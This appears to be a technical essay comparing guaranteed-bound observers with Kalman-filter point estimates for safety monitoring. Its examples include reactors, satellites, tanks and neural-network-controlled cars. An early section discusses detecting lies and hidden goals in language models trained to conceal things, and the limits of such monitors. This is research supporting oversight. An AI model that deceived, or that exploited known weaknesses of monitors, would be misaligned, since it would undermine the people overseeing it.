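# Guaranteed bounds and best estimates for monitoring the hidden states of learned systems

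## Hidden states, best estimates and guaranteed bounds

A hidden state is a quantity that matters for safety but that no instrument measures directly, so an overseer has to infer it. An aircraft's true position is an example, because its instruments give only noisy evidence of it. The overseer can infer a *point estimate* or an *envelope*. A point estimate is a single best value, often with a probability or a variance attached. An envelope is a set of values that its designer claims contains the hidden state. Control engineers have used both since the 1960s, and researchers now apply them to learned systems, meaning software such as neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on data.

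### A water level and a belief

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. The hidden state was the water level in the vessel that held the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no gauge for this level because the vessel was always full in normal operation. Operators instead read the level in the pressurizer, a separate tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, and took a high reading to mean that water covered the core. That inference depended on a condition that held in normal operation but failed that morning, when a relief valve on the pressurizer stuck open while the control room instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped as steam, but the pressurizer looked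 close to overfilling, so the staff cut back the emergency water and the core overheated.

A language model's beliefs are harder to determine than a water level. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. Suppose developers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) until it claims that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe the new claim. Or it may have learned to answer "green" to questions about the sky by reflex, without any belief about the color. The transcript looks the same in all three cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

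There is also a dispute over whether "belief" is the right word. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated this as a question about prediction. They asked for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three fields (one was whether to test a patient for kidney disease), and for each case they fitted a single number between 0 and 1 to represent the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, a number inferred from one group of answers ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. This is decent evidence that capable models have something worth estimating, at least where the unknown is a yes or a no, but it doesn't provide an independent measurement to check the estimate against.

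The state may not be a clear yes or no either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that playing a persona only partly shifts a model's internal representations of truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, notes that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. It therefore attributes a belief to a model only on stated grounds, such as that the model could not have done so well on its training data without internalising the fact.

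Researchers who try to read such states from the inside start with a model's *latents*, the internal vectors (long lists of numbers) in which a learned model represents its input. A *probe* is a small classifier they train on a network's internal activations to detect a property such as truthfulness.

### Observers, monitors and envelopes

An *observer* is an algorithm that infers a system's hidden state from its inputs and measurements. The best-known observer, the Kalman filter, produces a point estimate with a variance, while set-membership observers carry a set of possible states forward from one measurement to the next. A *monitor* is a procedure that watches a running system and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person. Many monitors contain an observer.

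Suppose a tank without a level gauge holds between 40 and 42 cubic metres of water at noon, and between 1 and 2 cubic metres drain out every hour. At one o'clock it must hold between 38 and 41 cubic metres. That interval is the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the system can be in at a given time, given its possible starting states and disturbances. It is also a *sound* envelope, meaning it is certain to contain the true value whenever the stated assumptions hold. A point estimate from the same information would be 39.5 cubic metres.

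Suppose a cautious engineer widens the interval to 35–44. It is still sound but larger than necessary, and the excess is its *conservatism*. If the pump below the tank needs at least 37 cubic metres, the engineer can conclude from the tight interval that the pump is safe to run, but not from the wider one. *Conservatism* therefore also means the number of safe cases that a monitor rejects because its envelope is too wide.

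### Three grades of guarantee

Every guarantee about a hidden state is conditional. What separates the three grades is the condition.

**Sound under stated bounds.** The tank's interval is certain to contain the true level as long as the starting level and the outflow stay within their limits. If a valve sticks open and 6 cubic metres drain away in the hour, the true level is 36 or less, but the monitor still shows 38–41, with no sign of a fault. The guarantee therefore requires that the equations describing the system are right and that every bound holds, including those on starting states, disturbances and sensor errors. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes worst-case guarantees as strong but hard to obtain, partly because they need assumptions about the environment, and says designers should make those assumptions explicit.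 Designers may be tempted to assume a lot, because assumptions can make a monitor's verdicts more precise. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) get this gain by letting users declare assumptions to a monitor whose inputs are imprecise or missing, but a false assumption would make the verdicts more precise just as easily.

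**Statistical coverage over repeated draws.** *Coverage* is the probability that a set contains the true value. A 99 per cent region misses it one time in a hundred on average, by design. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) explains this for two satellites about to pass each other. If one could replay the encounter many times with fresh tracking errors, 99 per cent of the regions would contain the true position, but the operator cannot tell from this whether today's region is one of them. This coverage depends on the draws behaving as the designer assumed. For the satellites, the tracking errors must follow a known bell-shaped distribution. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors on held-out data to build sets with a chosen coverage, requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new cases together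 would not change their joint distribution. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the data a monitor was calibrated on and the data it is used on, breaks that condition.

**A probability computed from a model.** The analyst writes down a full probabilistic model, including a prior (how likely each value is before any data arrive), and computes the chance that the system is unsafe. The guarantee holds only if the whole model is correct, and the computed probability does not show whether it is.

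Estimates of satellite collision risk can be badly misleading even when the noise model is correct. Two objects collide if their true distance at closest approach is less than their combined radius R. The usual method centres a bell curve of width S, the tracking error, on the estimated position and adds up the part that falls within R. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) points out that even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability of collision cannot exceed 1 − exp(−R²/2S²). With a tracking error ten times the combined radius, the analyst will always compute at least 99.5 per cent confidence that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. Errors that large are normal, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres. The paper calls this effect *false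 confidence*.

The arithmetic is correct, but the prior lowers the computed collision probability. It treats every position of the other object as equally likely, which makes a collision extremely improbable from the start. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a prior spread evenly over the volume that operators screen gives a collision a chance of around one in a million. The computed probabilities would be accurate on average over encounters that really were scattered that way, but this doesn't help an operator whose satellite is on a collision course.

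Balch and colleagues prove a general version. For any continuous probability distribution that expresses ignorance about a fixed quantity, one can draw a region around the true value so small that the distribution gives nearly all its probability to the false statement that the value lies outside it. Most statements of this kind would never come up in practice, but "the satellites will miss" is one that does. They conclude that the frequentists are right and the Bayesians wrong on this question. That seems too strong, since they also say that one has to check case by case whether the affected statements matter.

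Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, argue more narrowly that the problem can arise when a vague prior on positions is combined with a nonlinear quantity such as distance, and that a method calibrated to have correct coverage avoids it. In their example, the true distance is 1.99, a distance below 2.00 means a collision, and the tracking error is 2.5. From one noisy observation, the Bayesian 90 per cent interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes the true distance. The calibrated interval runs from 0 to 8.63, so it contains the true distance and does not rule out a collision.

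### Two alarm rules

A point-estimate monitor raises an alarm when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard form, in which each state of the system carries a risk, such as the probability of an imminent crash, and the monitor estimates the current state's risk from partial observations. Designers can make this estimate cautious. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that deliberately overestimates the risk when several models of the system remain possible.

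An envelope monitor has no threshold on probability. It returns one of three verdicts:

- *safe*, if every value in the envelope is safe;
- *unsafe*, if every value in the envelope is unsafe;
- *undecided*, if the envelope contains some of each.

The same logic is standard in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a monitor that considers every execution of the system compatible with what it has observed so far. It outputs "true" if the property being checked holds on all of them, "false" if it fails on all of them, and "?" otherwise. By contrast, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that always outputs "true" or "false", with a confidence level. This requires the further assumption that the system moves randomly between finitely many states and that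 every possible move has at least a known minimum probability.

Either kind of monitor can raise an alarm when the system is safe (a *false alarm*) or stay silent when it is unsafe (a *missed alarm*). Some papers score these errors against a computed risk instead of what happened. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), for example, requires an alarm whenever the risk exceeds an upper threshold and forbids one when the risk is below a lower threshold. A monitor can meet this standard and still miss accidents if the model used to compute the risk is wrong.

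With a sound envelope, the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" are never wrong while the assumptions hold, so the only difficulty is how to treat "undecided". An overseer who treats it as an alarm will miss no unsafe states but may raise a great many false alarms. One who doesn't will raise no false alarms but may miss a great many unsafe states.

The two rules can agree closely when data are good but differ when data are poor. Carpenter and colleagues consider two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, a tracking error of 100 metres in each direction, and a true distance of zero. Operators commonly dismiss a conjunction when the computed collision probability is below one in 10,000. In this set-up, that rule dismisses 2 per cent of the head-on collisions, about 200 times the rate one might expect from the threshold. It raises an alarm whenever the predicted miss is under roughly 280 metres.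 A rule that raises an alarm whenever the 99 per cent region touches the collision zone would do so at roughly 313 metres, so the two rules differ little in this case.

If the tracking error grows to 800 metres, the computed probability can no longer reach one in 10,000 whatever the data, so the probability rule never raises an alarm. The overlap rule raises one for any predicted miss under about 2.4 kilometres. This keeps missed alarms at 1 per cent or less, but Carpenter and colleagues consider the false alarm rate unacceptable and propose an interval on the miss distance alone to reduce it. Balch and colleagues attribute the probability rule's failure to the small, bounded collision zone, where a wide enough bell curve places very little probability. Not every point estimate fails in this way.

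### Signals an overseer can act on

An alarm can be correct but useless. The UK's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, asks in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm be relevant, have a defined response, and give the operator enough time to respond before the situation escalates.

Detection time is the easiest requirement to overlook in a proof. In one of Bollig's examples, an invisible error always leads to a visible signal eventually, so a monitor is certain to detect every error. But the delay has no upper limit, so for any deadline, some run of the system will pass it with the error still undetected. In another of his examples, the faulty and healthy runs look identical to the observer forever, so no monitor can tell them apart.

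Alarms also have to be rare enough for people to heed them. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, a lightning strike upset the process, and alarms then sounded more than once every two or three seconds for hours. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. Several operators did not notice liquid building up in the vessel that eventually overfilled. Conservatism can therefore reduce safety as well as convenience, and participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop worried that overstated worst cases could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe.

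Finally, the signal has to help operators choose a response. Alarms rang at Three Mile Island, but the staff did not realise from them that the reactor was losing coolant, and their next actions made the loss worse. An "undecided" verdict needs a planned response as much as an "unsafe" one does, perhaps a further measurement or a slower speed. How good the signal must be depends on the response. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses of a lie detector. The first is as one auditing tool among many, where a moderate signal is enough to justify a closer look. The second is to assert with 95 per cent confidence that a model does not believe it has some goal. They consider the first plausible with current methods and the second well out of reach.

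## Water tanks and an oscillator: set-membership observers beside the Kalman filter

Engineers have compared envelopes with point estimates for longest on systems whose equations they can write down, such as a chain of water tanks. The initial state, disturbances and sensor errors of such a system are still uncertain. A Kalman filter describes each of these by a mean and a variance, while a set-membership observer describes each by a set of possible values. The two algorithms are otherwise very similar.

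### Two recursions

Suppose the hidden state x becomes A·x + B·u + w at each step, where u is a known input and w is a disturbance. A sensor returns y = C·x + v, where v is its error. For one tank with a level sensor, x is the level and A and C both equal 1. For several states, A and C are matrices.

The Kalman filter carries forward an estimate m and a variance P. Merhy, Stoica Maniu and colleagues, in *Comparison between two state estimation techniques for linear systems*, lay out its two steps, which for a single state with its own sensor (C = 1) come to this:

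1. *Prediction.* Run the estimate through the equations as if nothing disturbed the system, and add the disturbance's variance Q: m⁻ = A·m + B·u and P⁻ = A²·P + Q.
2. *Correction.* Compute a gain K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), where R is the variance of the sensor error. Move the estimate towards the reading by that fraction, m = m⁻ + K·(y − m⁻), and shrink the variance to P = (1 − K)·P⁻.

The gain is close to 1 when the sensor is much better than the prediction, and close to 0 when it is much worse. The reading y does not appear in the formulas for K and P, so an engineer can work out the filter's stated uncertainty before any data arrive.

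The set-membership observer carries forward a set S. In the form that Althoff and Rath (2021), in *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give, it has three steps:

1. *Prediction.* Move every state in S through the equations and add every possible disturbance to each: S⁻ = A·S ⊕ B·u ⊕ W. The symbol ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another.
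2. *Measurement strip.* Collect every state that could have produced the reading, meaning every x with |C·x − y| ≤ σ, where σ is the largest possible sensor error. With two states and one sensor, this is a band across the plane that has no limit in the direction the sensor doesn't measure.
3. *Intersection.* Keep the states that lie in both the prediction and the strip.

Unlike the Kalman variance, the size of the resulting set depends on the reading. Norton (2007) points out in *Connections and Differences between Covariance-Based and Bound-Based Information Fusion* that a reading that barely overlaps the prediction leaves a very small set, even when the sensor is poor.

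Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit Witsenhausen with the set-based approach and Schweppe (1968) with the first practical algorithm, which kept an ellipsoid around the possible states. Their own recursion is even closer to the Kalman filter's. They first assume an "energy" limit, under which the weighted squares of the starting error, the disturbances and the sensor errors add up to at most 1 over the whole run. The set of possible states is then exactly an ellipsoid. Its centre obeys the Kalman filter's equation for the estimate, and the matrix that fixes its shape obeys the filter's equation for the variance. Only the ellipsoid's scale is new, and it shrinks as readings depart from predictions, because each departure uses up some of the energy limit.

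For real sensors, a separate limit on each error at each moment is a more practical assumption than a limit on the errors' total energy, which is rarely known. With separate limits, the exact set of possible states is not an ellipsoid, and Bertsekas and Rhodes could only compute an ellipsoid that contains it.

### One tank, two readings

A tank's level starts somewhere between 4 and 6 metres. Over the next minute it can rise or fall by up to 0.2 metres. A sensor with an error of at most 0.5 metres then reads 5.8 metres.

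The set observer predicts a level in [3.8, 6.2]. The reading allows [5.3, 6.3], so the intersection is [5.3, 6.2].

The Kalman filter needs variances, which an engineer might get by treating every value within each bound as equally likely. This gives 0.333 for the starting level, 0.013 for the drift and 0.083 for the sensor. The predicted variance is then 0.347 and the gain is 0.81, so the estimate moves from 5 to about 5.65 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

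Suppose the level must stay below 6.1 metres. The set contains values on both sides of this limit, so its verdict is "undecided". A bell curve with the filter's mean and standard deviation gives a risk of about 4 per cent. The percentage seems more useful because an overseer can distinguish 4 per cent from 40 per cent, but would see "undecided" in both cases. Whether 4 per cent is acceptable is a separate question about decision rules.

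The next reading is 7.0. The set observer predicts [5.1, 6.4], but the reading allows only [6.5, 7.5]. These intervals don't overlap, so the set of possible levels is empty. No level is consistent with everything the engineer assumed, so at least one assumption must be false. The sensor may be faulty, water may be coming in faster than the drift bound allows, or the level may never have been between 4 and 6, but the empty set doesn't show which.

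The Kalman filter has its own check, which compares the reading with the prediction. The gap (the residual) is about 1.35 metres, and its expected standard deviation is 0.40 metres, so the reading is about 3.3 standard deviations out. Any ordinary residual test would flag this, so both methods raise an alarm here. The set observer's alarm is stronger evidence that an assumption has failed, because the set is never empty while the assumptions hold. A residual this large turns up about once in 1,200 readings even if the noise really is normal, which would mean a false alarm roughly every ten minutes on a monitor that reads the tank every half-second.

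If the second reading had been 6.8, the strip would have been [6.3, 7.3] and the set would have shrunk to [6.3, 6.4], giving the verdict "unsafe". The Kalman filter would have given 6.21 metres and a 71 per cent risk, so its best estimate would have been a level that the set rules out. The set is far more informative here if the sensor bound is right. But if the bound is slightly too small, the set is narrowest just before it becomes empty, and its precision is then meaningless.

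### Shapes that replace the exact set

With one state, the set is always an interval and can be computed exactly. The exact set for several states is a polytope (a flat-sided solid), and Benavoli and Piga (2015), in *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering*, note that its number of corners grows exponentially with time. Observers therefore replace it with a simpler shape that contains it.

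An interval box is defined by a lower and an upper limit for each state, and an ellipsoid by a centre and a matrix. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point obtained by multiplying each generator by a number between −1 and +1 and adding the results to the centre. In the plane, this gives a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that those multipliers must satisfy, which lets it represent any polytope.

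The recursion needs three operations, and most shapes can't do all of them exactly:

| Shape | Linear map (A·S) | Minkowski sum | Intersection with a strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval box | Only in special cases, such as rescaling each state | Exact | Exact if the sensor measures a single state |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Too large | Too large |
| Zonotope | Exact | Exact | Too large |
| Constrained zonotope | Exact | Exact | Exact |

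Where an operation isn't exact, the observer encloses the result in a larger shape of the type it uses. This envelope still contains the true set, but the next step starts from the larger shape. For example, if a square rotates by 45 degrees and the observer encloses it in an upright square, the new square has twice the area. After ten such steps, the envelope has about a thousand times the area of the true set, which has only rotated. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and Cong, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Stability of Linear Set-Membership Filters*, warn that the resulting error can accumulate without limit.

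Constrained zonotopes avoid much of this but take more computation. Their lists of generators and equations grow with every step, so the observer has to trim them, and finding the limits on any one state means solving an optimisation problem. Althoff and Rath tested them on a linear six-state model of a car making a double lane change at 15 metres per second, with new readings every 10 milliseconds. Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest sets, or came within 5 per cent of them, for every state. They took a little over 3 milliseconds per step, but finding the limits took another 492 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 for ordinary zonotopes.

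The choice of shape strongly affected the width of the envelopes. For the car's sideways position, the tightest envelope reached about 9 centimetres either side of its centre, and one of the fastest zonotope methods reached 10. Two ellipsoid methods that use measurement strips reached about 9 and 17 *metres*, even though Althoff and Rath had given the ellipsoids smaller starting sets. All of these envelopes are sound under their own assumptions, but a lane-departure monitor that used one of those two ellipsoid methods would return "undecided" throughout the drive.

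### Fourteen observers on four benchmarks

The car model is linear, but most real systems are not. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) provides the first broad test of set-based observers on nonlinear systems. It compares 14 observers, all implemented in one software toolbox, on two systems, each in an easy and a hard version.

The Van der Pol oscillator has two states and a parameter μ that controls how nonlinear it is. Holzinger and Althoff used μ = 0.1 and μ = 5, with a sensor on only one state. The other system is a chain of water tanks, in which the outflow from each tank depends on the square root of its level. Levels start between 16 and 24 metres, and sensors cover 3 of the 6 tanks in the small version and 21 of the 30 in the large one. Each run was meant to last 100 steps.

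| Benchmark | Observers that finished | Time per step | Tightest shape | Loosest finisher, relative to tightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, μ = 0.1 | 14 of 14 | 1.6–27 ms | Ellipsoid | 4.7 times as wide |
| Oscillator, μ = 5 | 10 of 14 | 2.3–33 ms | Constrained zonotope | 8.0 times |
| 6 tanks | 12 of 14 | 2.3–95 ms | Constrained zonotope | 2.1 times |
| 30 tanks | 3 of 14 | 195–1,256 ms | Interval box | 1.1 times |

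Width here means the average width of the set over randomly chosen directions. The ranking of the methods changes from row to row. The ellipsoid method gave the tightest sets on the easy oscillator but failed on the hard one. Even the tightest sets on the hard oscillator were about six times as wide as the tightest on the easy one, and on average wider than the box of starting states.

Six observers had failed by step 40 of the 30-tank run. Two of them failed at the first step because their method checks every corner of a box, and a box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners. A third observer failed because its optimisation problem was too large. In the remaining failures, before and after step 40, the sets grew until the calculation broke down.

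Part of this growth comes from the wrapping effect, and nonlinearity adds a feedback loop. Many of these observers approximate the nonlinear equations with linear ones and add a bound on the approximation error to keep the envelope sound. That bound grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so a wider set makes the next one wider still. Measurements can break the loop by shrinking the set, but nine of the 30 tanks have no sensor.

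The slope of the square root becomes infinite as the water level approaches zero, so an envelope that stretches down towards an empty tank requires enormous error bounds. Once the envelope includes negative levels, the equations are undefined there and the run stops. A real tank can't hold a negative amount of water, so this failure comes from the envelope, not the system. Norton advises building physical limits such as non-negativity into the algorithm at every step. That would prevent square roots of negative numbers, but the slope would still be infinite at zero.

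The three surviving methods show that the task is possible. The best was an interval method called pDTDI, which cuts its box into slabs and moves each one separately. It is not strictly an interval observer, because it still intersects its bounds with the measurements. The geometric mean of the gap between its upper and lower limits on the water level was about 0.3 metres, down from 8 metres at the start and narrower than the 0.4-metre band of a single reading. It needed 326 milliseconds per step, within the half-second between readings. Another surviving method, a zonotope method that minimises volume, took 1,256 milliseconds per step, too slow to keep up with a real plant.

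An observer that failed on this benchmark might still work with different settings. Holzinger and Althoff found no single configuration that suited every method, and they say further tuning could improve individual results. In an earlier test, reported in *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021*, Althoff (2021) obtained bounds for 30 nonlinear tanks with three of the fast zonotope methods that dropped out in 2026. Althoff also warns that the sets are not guaranteed to converge on a nonlinear system, and recommends a separate fail-safe layer in case they grow too large. I think that in a monitor, an observer that can stop mid-run needs a fallback as much as the plant does.

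Holzinger and Althoff did not run a Kalman filter on these systems, so their results show what it takes to get a guarantee but not its advantage over a point estimate.

### Direct comparisons with the Kalman filter

Merhy and colleagues ran a Kalman filter and an ellipsoidal set observer side by side on two linear systems, each with two states, over ten steps. The Kalman filter took about 0.21 milliseconds per step and the set observer took about 9 milliseconds, roughly 40 times as long. The true state always stayed inside the guaranteed bounds, while the Kalman estimate sometimes fell outside them.

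The timing result is clear, but the accuracy result is weaker than it looks. The set observer assumed noise of at most 1 in size, while the Kalman filter assumed normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, which exceeds 1 in size about a third of the time. If the simulated noise kept within the bound, as the guarantee requires, then the filter assumed the largest variance such noise can have, three times that of evenly spread noise. Merhy and colleagues also compare a set with a single point. A fairer test would have drawn the filter's 95 per cent band and counted how often it missed the true value. Still, a best estimate outside the sound envelope is a real defect, because the assumptions rule it out. The tank reading of 6.8 also led to such an estimate.

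Other evidence is more favorable to the Kalman filter. Norton cites experiments from 1996 in which ellipsoidal bounding typically had a slightly higher mean-square error than Kalman filtering, but lost less accuracy when the noise was asymmetric.

The zonotopic Kalman filter combines the two methods. It is a set observer and gives guaranteed bounds, but it computes its gain with the Kalman formula, using a matrix built from the zonotope's generators in place of the covariance. In *Comparison of the guaranteed state estimator and the zonotopic Kalman filter*, Orihuela proved that this filter produces the same sets as an observer that intersects one measurement strip at a time, provided that the bounds on the sensors' errors are unrelated and the strip observer also minimises the size of its generators.

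A simulation on 100 random systems with four states and three sensors was consistent with this, with an average set size of 0.0601 for both methods. When all three sensors shared the same error, the zonotopic Kalman filter gave 0.0545 and the strip observer 0.0599, a difference of 9 per cent. The strip observer treats each sensor's worst case separately, so it cannot use the fact that the errors move together. The study shows that Kalman's arithmetic works just as well for shrinking a guaranteed set as for shrinking a variance. It doesn't test whether guaranteed bounds are better than best estimates, because neither method is the ordinary Kalman filter.

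### Bayes' rule applied to every distribution at once

Benavoli and Piga explain why the resemblance is so close. Saying only that the level lies in [4, 6] allows every probability distribution on that interval, including those that put all their weight on a single point. Bounds on the drift and the sensor error likewise allow every distribution within them. Suppose we take each combination of these distributions, predict with the ordinary rules of probability, and update with Bayes' rule. Benavoli and Piga prove that the results, taken together, are exactly the distributions on the set that a set-membership observer computes.

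In the tank example, these are all the distributions on [5.3, 6.2]. One of them puts all its weight on 5.3 and another puts it all on 6.2, so the probability of a level above 6.1 can be anything from 0 to 1. A Bayesian who won't favor any of these distributions over the others would therefore also answer "undecided".

The choice is about how much to assume, with several options between the extremes, and the same tank data give different risks under different assumptions. If every value within each bound is equally likely, exact use of Bayes' rule gives a risk of 1.8 per cent. The Kalman filter gives 4 per cent if we assume a bell curve, but Norton notes that Kalman's original derivation in 1960 did not assume a bell curve or any other distribution. If we assume only the means and variances, then by Cantelli's inequality the true level will be that far above the estimate at most 25 per cent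 of the time over repeated runs. If we assume only the bounds, the risk could be anything.

Benavoli and Piga stress that set-membership estimation is not equivalent to assuming a uniform distribution over the set, which is only one of the distributions the set allows. Treating "unknown" as "equally likely" is the same mistake that made satellite collisions look improbable.

Their result also allows hybrids, in which some errors have a distribution and others only a bound. *A New Kalman Filter Model for Nonlinear Systems Based on Ellipsoidal Bounding* (2018) splits the estimation error into a random part with a known covariance and an unknown part that stays inside an ellipsoid. This gives a set of possible means instead of one. If the tank estimate of 5.65 metres could be off by an unknown constant of up to 0.1 metres, on top of its random error, the risk of exceeding 6.1 would lie between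 about 1.6 and 8.5 per cent. An overseer might find that range more useful than "4 per cent" or "undecided".

The equivalence depends on the starting state, the disturbances and the sensor errors being unrelated, meaning that the value of one does not restrict the range of another. *Rethinking the Mathematical Framework and Optimality of Set-Membership Filtering* (Cong, Wang and Zhou, 2020) shows that the classical set observer gives the smallest possible set under this condition. If they are related, its set is still sound but may be larger than necessary.

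### When the bounds are guesses

The sensor bound of 0.5 metres must have come from a data sheet, a batch of tests, or somebody's judgement, and the guarantee means little if that bound is wrong. Merhy and colleagues concede that choosing such bounds takes good knowledge of the plant.

Suppose the true level at the first reading was 5.0 metres and the sensor read 0.8 too high. The set [5.3, 6.2] excludes the true level, but nothing indicates a problem because the set isn't empty. The Kalman filter handles this error better because a level of 5.0 is about 2.5 standard deviations below its estimate, which is unlikely but not impossible.

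A cautious engineer could double the sensor bound to 1.0 metre. The first set would then be [4.8, 6.2], which does contain 5.0. But the second reading, 7.0, would give [6.0, 6.4] instead of an empty set. Widening the bound for safety can therefore remove the contradiction that would reveal a fault.

But the filter's variances are also guesses, and it relies on a further assumption that is easier to overlook, that errors at different times are uncorrelated. If the level is constant and the sensor always reads 0.4 metres too high, then after 100 readings a Kalman filter with the variances above (and no drift) settles almost 0.4 metres too high. Its stated standard deviation is about 0.03, so the true level is about 14 standard deviations from the estimate. The residual test doesn't detect the error, because the readings agree with the wrong estimate. The set observer still encloses the true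 level, because an error of 0.4 is within its bound and so every strip, and every intersection of strips, contains that level. Norton counts this among the advantages of bounding, along with the fact that people with poor data can often state a worst case more easily than a distribution.

So the objection applies to both methods, but to different guesses. A set observer is vulnerable to a single error larger than its bound, so an engineer who worries about occasional wild readings has reason to prefer the Kalman filter, or at least to screen the readings first. The filter is vulnerable to modest errors that persist, which gives an engineer who worries about slow sensor drift good reason to prefer the set observer.

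Data can improve the bounds. Althoff and Rath point to conformance checking, which looks for disturbance and noise sets large enough for the model to account for the real system's recorded behaviour. Recordings can show that a bound is too small, but not that it is large enough for conditions that weren't recorded.

Checking for an empty set is the same kind of test, carried out while the system runs, but a wrong assumption about the starting state can leave the set empty permanently. In an example from Cong and colleagues (2022), the true starting state lies between −1 and 1, but the designer assumes it lies between 0 and 2. The first reading allows only values from −2 to −1, so the intersection is empty. It stays empty at every later step because there are no states left to move forward. In a Kalman filter, under mild conditions, the effect of a bad starting guess gradually fades. Cong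 and colleagues propose a set observer with the same property, using outer bounds that depend on the measurements and not on the starting set.

Without such a design, a monitor that reaches an empty set has detected a fault but has no estimate left. The tank's operator could restart from the latest reading alone, which gives [6.5, 7.5]. That is sound only if the sensor is working, and a faulty sensor may have emptied the set.

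## A vehicle under neural-network control: interval observers

Set observers have to transform, add and intersect shapes at every step, and most of them failed on the chain of 30 tanks. An interval observer needs less computation. It runs two ordinary estimators, one designed to stay above the true state and the other below it. Gouzé, Rapaport and Hadj-Sadok described interval observers for uncertain biological systems in 2000, and since 2021 several groups have used them to monitor vehicles controlled by neural networks. The usual test is adaptive cruise control, in which a network sets a car's acceleration as it follows another car. The state consists of both cars' positions, speeds and accelerations, and the sensors measure only some of these.

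### Two estimates on either side of the truth

Suppose the state x obeys dx/dt = A·x + u + d, where u is the effect of the controller and d is an unknown disturbance, and the sensors return y = C·x. Suppose also that the engineer knows limits on u and d, written u⁻ ≤ u ≤ u⁺ and d⁻ ≤ d ≤ d⁺. The observer runs two copies of the vehicle's equations:

- *Upper estimate:* dx⁺/dt = A·x⁺ + u⁺ + d⁺ + L·(y − C·x⁺)
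- *Lower estimate:* dx⁻/dt = A·x⁻ + u⁻ + d⁻ + L·(y − C·x⁻)

The last term corrects each estimate towards the reading, as in a Kalman filter, but here the engineer fixes the gain L in advance. Subtracting the true equation from the upper one gives the upper error e⁺ = x⁺ − x:

de⁺/dt = (A − L·C)·e⁺ + (u⁺ − u) + (d⁺ − d)

The lower error, e⁻ = x − x⁻, satisfies an equation of the same form. The envelope is sound if no component of either error ever becomes negative.

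Errors stay non-negative if they start that way and A − L·C is a Metzler matrix, meaning that every off-diagonal entry is zero or more. Suppose one component of the error falls to zero while the others are still positive. Its rate of change is then the sum of the other errors, each multiplied by an off-diagonal entry, plus the two brackets. None of these terms is negative, so the component cannot fall below zero. For an observer that works in discrete time, the diagonal entries must be non-negative as well.

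**The width stays bounded** if every eigenvalue of A − L·C also has a negative real part. The width w = x⁺ − x⁻ obeys dw/dt = (A − L·C)·w + (u⁺ − u⁻) + (d⁺ − d⁻), so the first term shrinks the interval while the uncertainty about u and d widens it. Without this condition, the bounds could still be sound but move apart without limit.

The two conditions can conflict. For example, a car has position p and speed v, its unknown acceleration lies between −3 and 2 m/s², and its only sensor reads position. With gains l₁ for position and l₂ for speed, the bottom-left entry of A − L·C is −l₂, so the first condition requires l₂ ≤ 0, but the second requires l₂ > 0. When an ordinary observer's position estimate is ahead of the measured position, the observer also lowers its speed estimate. An upper estimate can't safely be corrected this way, because its speed might be only just above the true speed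 and could fall below it.

A speed sensor solves the problem. If each estimate uses only its own sensor, with a gain of 5 per second, the speed interval settles at a width of 1 m/s and the position interval at 0.2 m. With perfect sensors, a higher gain narrows both. If the speed reading can be wrong by up to V, the speed interval settles at a width of 5/gain + 2V, which is always wider than the reading's own band of 2V because the observer never intersects its interval with that band. The observer's possible uses are therefore to bound quantities that no sensor reads, to predict the next reading, and to check readings against each other.

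### Bounding a network's output

The limits u⁻ and u⁺ have to come from the neural network. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, computes them by interval arithmetic, one layer at a time. Each neuron applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The largest possible sum uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight, and the smallest uses the reverse. If the activation function never decreases, applying it to these two sums gives the neuron's limits, which go on to the next layer. Xiang calls the two calculations auxiliary networks. Together they take about as much computation as running the network twice. By comparison, Xiang notes that verifying some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network took more than 100 hours.

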